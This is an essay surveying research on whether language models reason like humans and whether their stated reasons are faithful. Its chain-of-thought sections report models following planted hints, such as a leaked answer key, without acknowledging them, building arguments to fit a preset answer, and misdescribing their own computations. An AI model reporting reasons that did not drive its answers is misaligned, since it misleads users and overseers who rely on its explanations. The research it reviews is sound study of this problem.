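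Unevenness within a subject is more damaging because it makes the pattern of recognised reasons harder to understand, as with Eric's ticket prices. The pattern is similarly hard to understand when a model can work out the crossings for a small boat but doesn't notice that a large one makes them unnecessary. Failing an altered puzzle can therefore count more heavily against a model's receptivity than a low score in trip planning, even though planning errors matter more to a traveller.

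A sceptic who relies on altered puzzles has to explain why they should outweigh success in mathematics. One reason is that each puzzle isolates a single decisive consideration and tests whether the model detects it. Failures on these puzzles support the conclusion that a familiar answer can make a model miss an obvious reason, but they don't show that the model misses reasons when it has no familiar answer, as with a new competition problem.

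Anyone who cites success in mathematics as evidence that models can be guided by reasons has to explain why that success should carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, developers can check many answers automatically, which makes it easy to reward correct reasoning in training, and a problem usually states everything that has to be taken into account. A host planning dinner, by contrast, has to remember a guest's allergy while she is thinking about dessert. Success in mathematics is good evidence that a model can follow reasons once they are stated, but much weaker evidence that it will notice them unprompted.

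## Whether models err as humans do, and whether it matters

When critics list the failures of language models, defenders often reply that people fail in the same ways. Since 2022, researchers have tested this claim by giving people and models the same kinds of problem, or by comparing models' answers with published human results. They have found many errors that models share with people, especially in weaker models, and some model errors that have no obvious human counterpart.

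### Intuitive mistakes that came and went

A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave after 60 days. How long did it take to fill half the cave? Many people answer 30 days, because 30 is half of 60. The right answer is 59, since the last doubling takes the cave from half full to full.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) prepared 150 new puzzles that, like this one, have a tempting wrong answer. They gave a few to each of 500 people and all 150 to a series of OpenAI models, eventually including GPT-4.

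| | Right | Tempting mistake | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The earliest and smallest models mostly made other mistakes, such as answering "a lot". The tempting mistake became common only in models that could handle the question well enough to make it, and it disappeared as models improved further.

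Writing out the steps explains part of the improvement. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, the tempting mistakes fell from 80% to 29% of its answers, though many others were then wrong in different ways. But GPT-4 still got 88% right when they told it to answer as briefly as possible without explaining. They compare this to a person's well-trained intuition. The model may instead have learned a trick for each type of puzzle. GPT-3's accuracy on puzzles like the one about the bats rose from 12% to 92% after the researchers showed it seven solved examples, and the answer to every such puzzle is the total time minus one.

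### Believable conclusions

Suppose that all students read, and that some readers write essays. Many people think it follows that some students write essays. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, far fewer people think it follows that some students are professors. The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not be students. Psychologists call this a content effect: how well people reason depends on what a problem is about, even when its logic stays the same.

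Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether the content of a problem affects how people and models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 reason about it. Both did well on simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and the content made little difference. On syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. On Wason's card task, both generally did better when the rule described a realistic situation. The models were also less confident about the comparisons and syllogisms that people took longer to answer.

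The models' average results were similar to people's, but their individual mistakes matched less well. With a rule like "every card with a D has a 3 on the back", people often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. The models made this mistake less often, but more often chose a card like K, which can't break the rule. Part of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

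*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) removed the influence of believability by using syllogisms about unrelated groups, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. It compared the answers of four sizes of PaLM 2 with those of 139 people on all 64 forms of syllogism. In 27 of these forms, the premises imply a conclusion about the two groups they don't directly connect. People were right about half the time on these 27, and the best model about 75% of the time. The forms that were hard for the models were also hard for people, though the larger models solved some that most people got wrong.

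The models and people made some of the same errors. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, but people gave it only 3% of the time. The models also tended to make the mistakes that people make most confidently, and larger models did so slightly more than smaller ones.

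In the other 37 forms, the right answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give this answer, but the models almost never gave it, so they scored close to zero. A model that is right 75% of the time on 27 forms and never on the other 37 is right about 32% of the time overall. Eisape and colleagues found that asking in a different way could elicit the answer, so the models' failure may be due more to the prompt than to their grasp of logic. Even so, whether researchers conclude that models reason like people can depend heavily on which problems they count.

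Believability has a much smaller effect on more recent models, though not on all of them. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested models on syllogisms where logic and belief agree and on syllogisms where they conflict. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell from 82% to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, but only from 100% to 98.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a model to reason before answering didn't guarantee a small drop, since the accuracy of Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking fell from 86% to 58%.

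### Errors unlike the familiar human ones

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve problems from research on human biases, including the Linda problem and the card task, and posed each problem ten times. In all seven models, most wrong answers were different from the one that the relevant human bias would produce. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in 22% of its answers and some other mistake in 44%. For GPT-4, the figures were 4% and 15%.

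Some of these other mistakes are very odd. In a puzzle about a game show, a contestant has to decide whether to keep the door she first chose or switch to another. Llama 2 7B stated that she would lose if she kept her door and win if she switched, but concluded that switching made no difference. Google's Bard correctly explained why two letters needed turning over to check a rule about postage, but named only one of them in its answer.

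The models also often answered a problem correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi regard this inconsistency as a further kind of irrationality and a clear difference from people. The comparison is unfair, because experimenters usually ask a person each question only once, so we don't know how often people would change their answers. Some of the inconsistency also comes from the random selection of tokens, which Hagendorff and colleagues turned off.

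Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's finding about the kinds of mistakes is more secure, but it is also limited, because they tested no people and counted a mistake as human-like only if it matched the bias that the problem was designed to reveal. People make other mistakes on these problems too. Even so, few people would write that switching wins and keeping loses, and then conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

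### Comparisons with newer models

According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, the latest commercial models no longer make the bias errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. Those tests are famous, so the models may have learned the answers. Three studies from 2026 used less familiar problems.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models about everyday situations. In one, a drink or dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, which 79% of people gave for coffee but fewer than 1% gave for stew. Changes like this affected people and models in similar ways. Across types of question, the accuracy of the model gemma-4-12b had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, out of a maximum of 1.

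When Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and repeated some of the questions, people who had got one wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again, so their mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. But their accuracy on the two attempts was only moderately consistent, so people are somewhat inconsistent too.

The strongest models made fewer of these mistakes, so they resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people.

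Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off components inside weaker models. Switching off those most sensitive to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of someone, made the models' answers much less like people's than switching off those sensitive to relations such as "north of". They conclude that pattern matching makes the models' reasoning human-like, and that people probably rely on it heavily too. The first conclusion has good support for the models they examined, but the second rests only on similar behaviour, because nobody can switch off components in a person in the same way. Some of the human errors may also be more sensible than they look. People usually heat stew on a stove, so if someone mentions both, it's natural to assume that Ali is about to heat the stew.

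LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to coloured-grid puzzles. They used data from more than 1,700 people and tested two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong grid, another language model proposed small changes to a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and the researchers kept the changes that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. Each altered program is a guess at the rule the person or model used.

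In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Both people and models often used rules that were too simple, fitted only some of the examples, or relied on the wrong feature. GPT-OSS oversimplified less when it put more effort into reasoning. This suggests that people and models make similar errors because both settle for a good-enough rule when finding a better one takes more effort.

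The method reproduced only about half of the people's errors and between 52% and 63% of the models'. The rest may be less alike, since the method can find only errors that are close to a correct solution. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and those of each model was only about 0.3, while the models' correlations with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. (Three of the four sets of model results came from the same model, which presumably raises the agreement among them.)

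In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases. Each of 30 short management problems came in two versions, one containing something that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. Kraishan measured how far this moved the average answer, as a share of the answer scale, and counted shifts in the direction typical of people as positive.

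Only anchoring, a pull towards a number mentioned earlier, affected the models in the same direction as people. Its score was +0.16, or 1.6 steps on a scale with eleven options. Framing scored −0.34, which means that wording that pushes people one way pushed the models the other way, by about 3.4 steps on such a scale. The results for the other four biases were less certain, partly because each bias was tested with only five problems. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the models' sensitivity to the irrelevant features. Kraishan tested no people, so the human direction comes from earlier research.

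A framing effect that runs in the opposite direction from the human one is no better than the human one. If two wordings give the same information, a model whose choice depends on the wording has failed to respond to the reasons, whichever wording leads to which choice. We should therefore be careful about treating a difference from humans as either an improvement or a sign of something worse.

### Where the models' biases come from

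In their survey of reasoning failures, Song and colleagues identify three sources of bias in models. The first is human writing. If people often accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, a model that predicts what they write may learn to do so too. The second is the network's architecture. Most language models can use earlier tokens but not later ones when processing each token, so the order of information can matter even if nothing in the training text favours one order. The third is later training on human ratings. If raters prefer answers that share their biases, the training rewards those biases.

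A bias that comes only from raters should be absent from base models, which have undergone only pretraining. Eisape and colleagues found human-like fallacies in such models, so ratings can't explain those fallacies. But Kraishan describes earlier research by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) introduced biases that the base model had lacked. Different biases may therefore have different sources.

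Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model whose bias comes from its training text might have copied people's mistakes, or that people and models might have arrived at the same habits independently. Most of what we hear and read is believable and true, so relying on believability usually helps people draw accurate conclusions and helps models predict text. The researchers propose changing the training text or the training objective to see which features produce content effects. If a model trained on text without human reasoning errors still favoured believable conclusions, copying couldn't explain its bias.

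### Biases that may not be mistakes

Some apparent biases may be reasonable. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad defends what he calls cautious optimism about models. He draws on the theory of bounded rationality, which others have used to defend human heuristics, and argues that researchers sometimes see bias where there is none, or where the behaviour is desirable. He considers three alleged biases: the effect of background knowledge on conditional reasoning, a bias in extracting information about how drugs interact, and anchoring when models write code.

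Such a defence might work for code. If a programmer's prompt includes a partly finished program, it is often sensible for the model to stay close to it, since the programmer presumably wrote it that way for a reason. Background knowledge can be relevant too. If an argument looks sound but leads to an absurd conclusion, that is a reason to check the premises again. But it isn't a reason to deny that the conclusion follows from them, so this defence fails when the question is only whether the argument is valid.

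Thorstad doesn't defend every bias. He accepts that the framing effect is real and undesirable, citing a 2023 study by Talboy and Fuller in which models responded to the framing of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem as people do. The defence of anchoring in code also wouldn't cover Kraishan's results, because the numbers in those problems were irrelevant by design. Thorstad's case is a good reason to ask what a model is responding to when it seems biased before counting the response as an error, but each bias has to be defended separately.

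### What shared errors would show

Studdiford and Lupyan argue from their results that if sensitivity to irrelevant content showed that models don't really reason, it would show the same about people, a conclusion they think is dubious. This is the parity reply, with better evidence that models and people make similar errors. It works well against a critic who relies on content effects alone.

But shared mistakes can also be a sign of copying. When two students make the same unusual mistakes, their teacher suspects that one copied from the other. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so we might expect human-like errors even from a system that only reproduced what people write. If such errors are equally likely whether or not a model can respond to reasons, they are not evidence either way.

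Simple copying doesn't explain the results very well. Hagendorff and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so the models couldn't have copied the wrong answers to them from their training text. At most they had learned a human tendency. Copying explains the grid puzzle results even less well, because people presumably publish few descriptions of their mistaken rules for colouring grids.

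Even if copying did explain the errors, it would matter less than it seems to. People also pick up bad habits of reasoning from one another, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. Someone who learned from her parents that a run of bad luck makes a win more likely still has a reason for her next bet, though a bad one. We would stop thinking of her as responding to reasons about betting only if no explanation or experience could change her mind. The doctors who made the error that Tversky and Kahneman studied recognised it once someone pointed it out. So it would be better to test models by correcting them than by checking whether their errors resemble ours. We could show a model what is wrong with a human-like answer and see whether it then avoids the mistake in new problems, while rejecting equally confident but mistaken corrections.

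### Failing at what should be easiest

Differences between human and model errors can seem to count against a model more than the number of errors does. Cappelen and Dever call this objection Bizarre Error. If someone adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975, which is ten too low, we still think she can add. If she says that one plus one is three, we begin to doubt it. Anyone who can add should find the second sum easy, though her answer to it isn't wildly wrong, as the answers in the Off the Rails objection are. Cappelen and Dever give the reversal curse and failure to rearrange a stack of two blocks as examples of such errors in models.

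They offer two replies. One is that people sometimes fail at very simple tasks for no apparent reason. This is true, but it accounts only for occasional slips, not for a model's regular failures at one kind of easy task.

Cappelen and Dever's more interesting reply concerns visual illusions. The inside of a hollow mask appears to bulge outwards like a real face. Human vision developed in a world where objects, including faces, mostly curve outwards, and it interprets what we see accordingly. This works well in normal conditions and misleads us in front of a hollow mask, but nobody concludes from the mistake that we can't see. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model has its own normal conditions, set by its design and training rather than by evolution. A task that is easy for us may fall outside those conditions, and failing at it then wouldn't show that the model lacks the capacity.

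LeGris and colleagues found that people and models tended to fail on different grid puzzles, which fits the idea that difficulty differs between them. But the reply also needs a way to identify a model's abnormal conditions without referring to its failures. We can do this for people looking at a hollow mask. The mask is abnormal because it curves inwards, while faces curve outwards, and knowing this lets us predict that other hollow faces will fool people too. If all we know about a model's abnormal conditions is that the model fails in them, then saying that it fails only in abnormal conditions just means that it fails when it fails. Any error could be excused in this way, however simple the task. Cappelen and Dever say they are not offering a "blank check" and deny that every failure is merely abnormal, but they don't say how to identify a model's normal conditions independently of its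 successes.

Researchers could define normal conditions by similarity to the training data. They could then predict failures before testing for them, at least when they know what the data contain. But the hypothesis of approximate retrieval also predicts that performance falls as problems become less familiar. A defender who accepts this definition can still credit the model with a capacity, but perhaps only a narrow one. Human vision depends on faces curving outwards, yet it works for millions of faces we have never seen. A model's capacity would be similarly broad if it needed only clear wording and a problem of moderate length, but it would be little more than a memory for puzzles if it worked only on those already published.

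Another way to define normal conditions would be to look at what developers built the model to do, since Cappelen and Dever count design as well as training. Developers build chatbots to answer ordinary questions from anyone. A question about a farmer with a large boat then falls well within normal conditions, so the stock answer is a real failure. Far fewer errors are excusable by this standard than by the first.

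The comparison with illusions also leaves out people's ability to disbelieve what they see. Someone who knows that the mask is hollow still sees it bulge, but her belief responds to what she knows, so she doesn't think that it bulges or expect to touch a nose. An equivalent test would be to tell a model that a number in the prompt is irrelevant and see whether its answer still moves towards that number. Kraishan tried something weaker, telling models to restate every number before they answered. This reduced the average anchoring effect by only about a tenth, and with five problems the reduction could have been due to chance.

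### When a non-rational explanation is better

Social scientists face a similar problem when they study unfamiliar cultures. Suppose a visitor sees villagers pour beer on a field before they sow it. She might conclude that they have a false belief about what makes crops grow, but they may be thanking their ancestors and not expect the beer to affect the soil. Or one villager may spill some because his hand shakes, and so have no reason for it.

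In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026), Browning and Theunissen argue that approaches from these debates can help us understand why impressive models behave in apparently irrational ways. They favour approaches that are pluralist, allowing for more than one kind of explanation, and pragmatic, choosing among explanations by how well they serve our purposes. They think this helps to show when it is right to call behaviour irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

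The visitor's three explanations have counterparts for language models. A model that stays close to a programmer's unfinished code may seem biased when it is responding sensibly to what the programmer wants. A model that reasons from a false belief, as Clara did about her guest, has a mistaken reason for its answer. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, the explanation needn't mention reasons, just as with a shaking hand.

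This differs from Hofweber and colleagues' question of whether norms of rationality apply to a model at all. Those norms apply to the villager, but spilling the beer still has a non-rational explanation. Similarly, a model that usually responds to reasons could produce some answers that have nothing to do with reasons. Such an error counts against the model's responsiveness only to the extent that its cause also affects other answers.

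An explanation is useful partly for what it lets us predict. If Llama 2 had misunderstood the rules of the game show, explaining them should have changed its conclusion, and the change should have carried over to a version with different prizes. If its conclusion still didn't follow from what it had just written about keeping and switching, we would learn more by looking for a fault in how the network produces text than by asking what reason it had.

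## Stated reasons, and whether guidance requires grasping them

Asking is the simplest way to find out why someone did something, but a sincere answer can be false. Suppose Ben left the walnuts out of his cake because the shop had none. He later hears about his guest's allergy and sincerely tells people he left them out for the guest's sake. Psychologists call this kind of answer a confabulation.

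Language models also produce explanations of what they do, either when a user asks or in the chain of thought that many of them write before answering. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. If chains of thought are often unfaithful, a critic may conclude that the stated reasons are just more text and that no reason guided the model.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

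Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside a model by putting something in the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that the models often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong, and justified it in detail without mentioning the pattern. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

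In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained specifically to reason. They added one of six kinds of hint to each question and looked at the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models rely on such hints more often, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

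Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint:

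| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

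The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The higher rates therefore do not show a large improvement since 2025.

The result also depends on the method of judging. A second method, which looked for telltale words before asking other models about the unclear cases, gave an acknowledgement rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. A model can mention the professor in its chain of thought without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for its answer. The second method counts that as an acknowledgement, but the first may not.

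By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it, but some final answers may leave out the hint simply because they are short.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave something out without saying anything false. No short text could list everything that influenced a large network. They took chains of thought from three small models that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that a hint can change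 the answer by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought.

Zaman and Srivastava also make a weaker argument. When one model answered the same question 16 times after a hint from a professor, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. They think this suggests that the chains of thought that left it out were merely incomplete. But mentioning the hint once doesn't make the answers that omit it candid. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

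### Arguments made to fit an answer

Users rarely plant misleading hints, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. They put each question to each of 15 models ten times.

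Some models leaned towards yes or no on a given type of question and produced arguments to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one of them it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

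The researchers found this pattern in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, in 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and in only two pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They acknowledge that reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, in which case the argument it gives could be its actual basis for the answer. But they could partly detect the bias in a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning, which suggests that the answer sometimes came first.

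These cases are stronger evidence than the hints against the claim that reasons guide models. A model's leaning towards answering "no" is not a reason to think that a salt flat isn't south of a river, so when the answer results from that leaning, the model isn't guided by a reason. However, such cases were rare in the best models of early 2025.

### Adding one way and describing another

Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the approximate size of the total, and the other worked out its last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95. When a user asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1.

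Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The model's explanation misdescribes the process, but the numbers in the question could still have guided the answer. Both processes depend on those numbers, and together they would give a different total if the question had 58 instead of 59. Similarly, a person who recognises a friend across the street may be quite wrong about how her brain did it and still be right that she is responding to her friend.

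In another of Anthropic's findings, an answer suggested in the prompt determined the calculation that was supposed to support it. The model had to calculate a quantity that involved the cosine of a large number, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. Barez and colleagues describe how the model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as though it had calculated that value.

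### Right answers after invalid steps

A chain of thought can also contain an error that has no effect on the result. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle whose longest side is 13. A model may write that the side is 16, then use 13 when it adds up the three sides, without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues found models using a clearly illogical step to reach a correct conclusion on hard mathematics problems, then presenting the result as proved. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

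Millière and Buckner describe evidence that the validity of a chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains of thought. When a person works out a proof on paper, each line normally supplies what she needs for the next. In a language model, the text may help in some other way, perhaps because writing more tokens allows more computation, whatever the words mean.

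So a valid-looking chain of thought is poor evidence that the model reasoned that way, and an invalid chain doesn't give us much reason to conclude that the model didn't reason at all. The triangle example suggests that the model had the correct length available somewhere, although it wrote the wrong one. The more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava did a cruder version of this with their three dots.

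### Stockings and faces

People's explanations of their own choices can be just as wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers had to pick the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when the researchers asked about it directly.

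Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the face that the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting suspicions they voiced only afterwards. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

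Young's first hint, a false claim that the models had previously given a particular answer, resembles this experiment. The models switched to that answer in about 11% of cases and acknowledged the hint in only about a third of those. The comparison isn't exact, since a model usually has no memory of earlier conversations and can't check the claim, whereas the participants had made their real choice seconds before.

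None of these experiments shows how often explanations are false in ordinary life. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair, and any reason they gave was likely to be invented. When someone says she is at the airport because she has agreed to give a lecture, her explanation is usually correct, and we can confirm it by seeing where she goes next.

### What a false explanation leaves open

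Suppose Ben left the walnuts out because the shop had none, but says he did it because of the allergy. His explanation is false, since the allergy didn't guide him, but the lack of walnuts did, and that is a good reason to bake without them. So a false explanation lets us infer that the stated reason wasn't the one that operated, but not that there was no reason.

The hint experiments often fit this description. A professor's opinion is evidence about the right answer, and an answer key is much better evidence. A model that changes its answer because of either may have responded to a reason that it didn't state. That reason may even be better than the argument it gave. The same isn't true of the shoppers, because being on the right is no reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

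As with a user's objection, researchers could test whether a model treats a hint as evidence by changing how reliable the hint is. For example, they could tell the model that the answer key belongs to a different exam. If the model then ignores the key, it had been treating the key as evidence, whether or not this appears in its chain of thought.

False explanations weaken the evidence from interviews like the one Fischer and Ravizza imagine, because a model could give reasons that form an intelligible pattern but have little to do with what it does. The stockings experiment suggests that people could do this too.

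### A model that made no errors

Some philosophers doubt that reasons would guide a language model even if it were never wrong, never contradicted itself, drew every relevant conclusion, acted on its judgements and always explained itself correctly. They think it would be closer to a pocket calculator, which gives correct sums but does not respond to reasons as an accountant does. Undemanding accounts of agency, such as Butlin's, would not rule out such a model as an agent, but these philosophers think that guidance by reasons requires more than that kind of agency.

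One demand is the taking condition, which the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed in 2014. As Millière and Buckner explain it, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. Suppose an old advertising jingle makes someone think of danger whenever he thinks of walnuts. One thought causes the other, but he hasn't inferred anything. Anna does infer that walnuts are dangerous to her guest, because she takes his allergy to show that they are. The condition is meant to capture this difference, but we can't tell from a model's correct answer whether the model inferred it or only made an association.

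"Taking" is hard to define. If it is a further belief that the allergy justifies the conclusion, Anna seems to need that belief as an extra premise. She would then have to take the enlarged set of premises to justify the conclusion, which requires yet another belief, and so on without end. If taking is something less than a belief, such as a disposition to give up the conclusion when its support disappears, the regress stops, but a machine could then have it too.

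The usual objection to the condition is that it over-intellectualises reasoning. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that people reason unconsciously and that some animals reason too. Anna may reach past the walnut oil while chatting to a friend, without thinking about what justifies what. A cat may stop using its flap while the neighbour's dog is waiting outside, and start again when the dog has gone. The cat seems to respond to a reason, but it presumably has no view about justification.

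A defender of the condition could accept these examples and say that they involve something simpler than inference. That is reasonable as a claim about inference, but it makes the condition less useful to someone who denies that reasons guide language models. If a cat can be guided by a reason without meeting the condition, a model might be too.

### Commitments one can be held to

The philosopher Robert Brandom starts from conversation. On his view, someone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment, and others are entitled to hold her to it. They can point out what follows from the claim and ask her to defend it, and if it conflicts with something else she has said, she may have to withdraw one of them. What follows also depends on her other commitments. If she says that a berry is red, this suggests that it is ripe if it is a raspberry, but a red blackberry is unripe. Giving a reason, on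 this account, means changing what one is committed to or entitled to say.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to a conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. The model first argued that a ban on artificial boyfriends and girlfriends would be disproportionate, partly because they give lonely people genuine comfort. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider in terms such as "manipulative targeting". It called for stricter regulation but still considered a ban disproportionate. Finally, Muhammad told it to suppose that long-term studies had found these products make users more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model agreed that this conflicted with its earlier claim, but never said outright that the claim was false. It said that a ban would become easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread.

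Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how one should revise a view but didn't fully revise its own. One conversation is weak evidence for this, and the model's caution may have been appropriate, since a careful person asked a hypothetical question about unspecified studies would also answer conditionally. Muhammad concedes that few everyday conversations would meet such a strict standard, because people forget what they said and gloss over their reversals.

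Brandom's demand would also exclude babies and animals, which make no assertions. That is no problem for an account of *giving* reasons, since they don't give any. But a toddler who keeps away from a hot stove has a reason to do so and acts on it, long before anyone can hold her to a claim about stoves. Being guided by reasons therefore differs from being answerable for them, which may require a social standing that a chatbot lacks. If Anna tells her guests that a cake is safe and it isn't, they will trust her less next time. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh may not remember what it said before, even if what it said was accurate.

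A different approach is to look for commitment in what a system can do. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out that people can be committed to a norm and still break it, if they accept criticism and try to do better. He argues that a system is committed to a goal if it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity, which is the ability to keep doing as well as its limits allow by changing its strategy when those limits change. A host committed to her guest's safety might read every label when she has an hour, but check only the ingredients most likely to be unsafe when she has five minutes. A host who merely follows a routine would start reading every label even with five minutes, and run out of time.

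On this account, a system can make errors and still be committed to something, and researchers can test for commitment without locating a belief inside the machine. It is less clear whether passing the test is enough to show commitment. A chess program that searches fewer moves when it is short of time comes close to passing, but many people would hesitate to say that it is committed to winning. Brandom would presumably add that nobody can hold the program to anything.

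### Sampling and choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes the most sweeping objection, that language models cannot be morally responsible and that reasons don't guide their outputs. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and that such an agent needs two things models lack.

The first is intrinsic intentionality, the property of being about something without depending on anyone else's interpretation. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the device is faulty rather than mistaken. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet argues that models learn only how words relate to other words, so their output has meaning for readers but not for the models themselves.

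The second is self-attributed action, the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own and answer for them. We blame a person for deceiving us but not for harm she does during an epileptic seizure, because only the deception expresses something she was committed to doing.

The title refers to the random selection of tokens, which may look like choosing among alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness makes an output unpredictable without making it anyone's own. He is right, but that isn't evidence that models don't choose. Developers can turn the randomness off, and it would still be an open question whether reasons guide the model. If reasons do influence the output, they do so earlier, when the network computes the token probabilities.

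Keshet says much the same about models that reason before answering. They may produce several candidate answers and pick the most common one, but he thinks this is still statistical selection, because the model doesn't evaluate reasons as reasons. His argument comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A neuroscientist could describe Anna's deliberation entirely in terms of cells and signals, and it would still be true that the allergy persuaded her.

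So the argument has to rest on intrinsic intentionality and self-attribution. Philosophers who explain meaning by function would say that training can give a model internal states that are about the world. Keshet can answer that such states still mean nothing *to the model*. They disagree about what meaning requires, and a higher test score wouldn't support either view.

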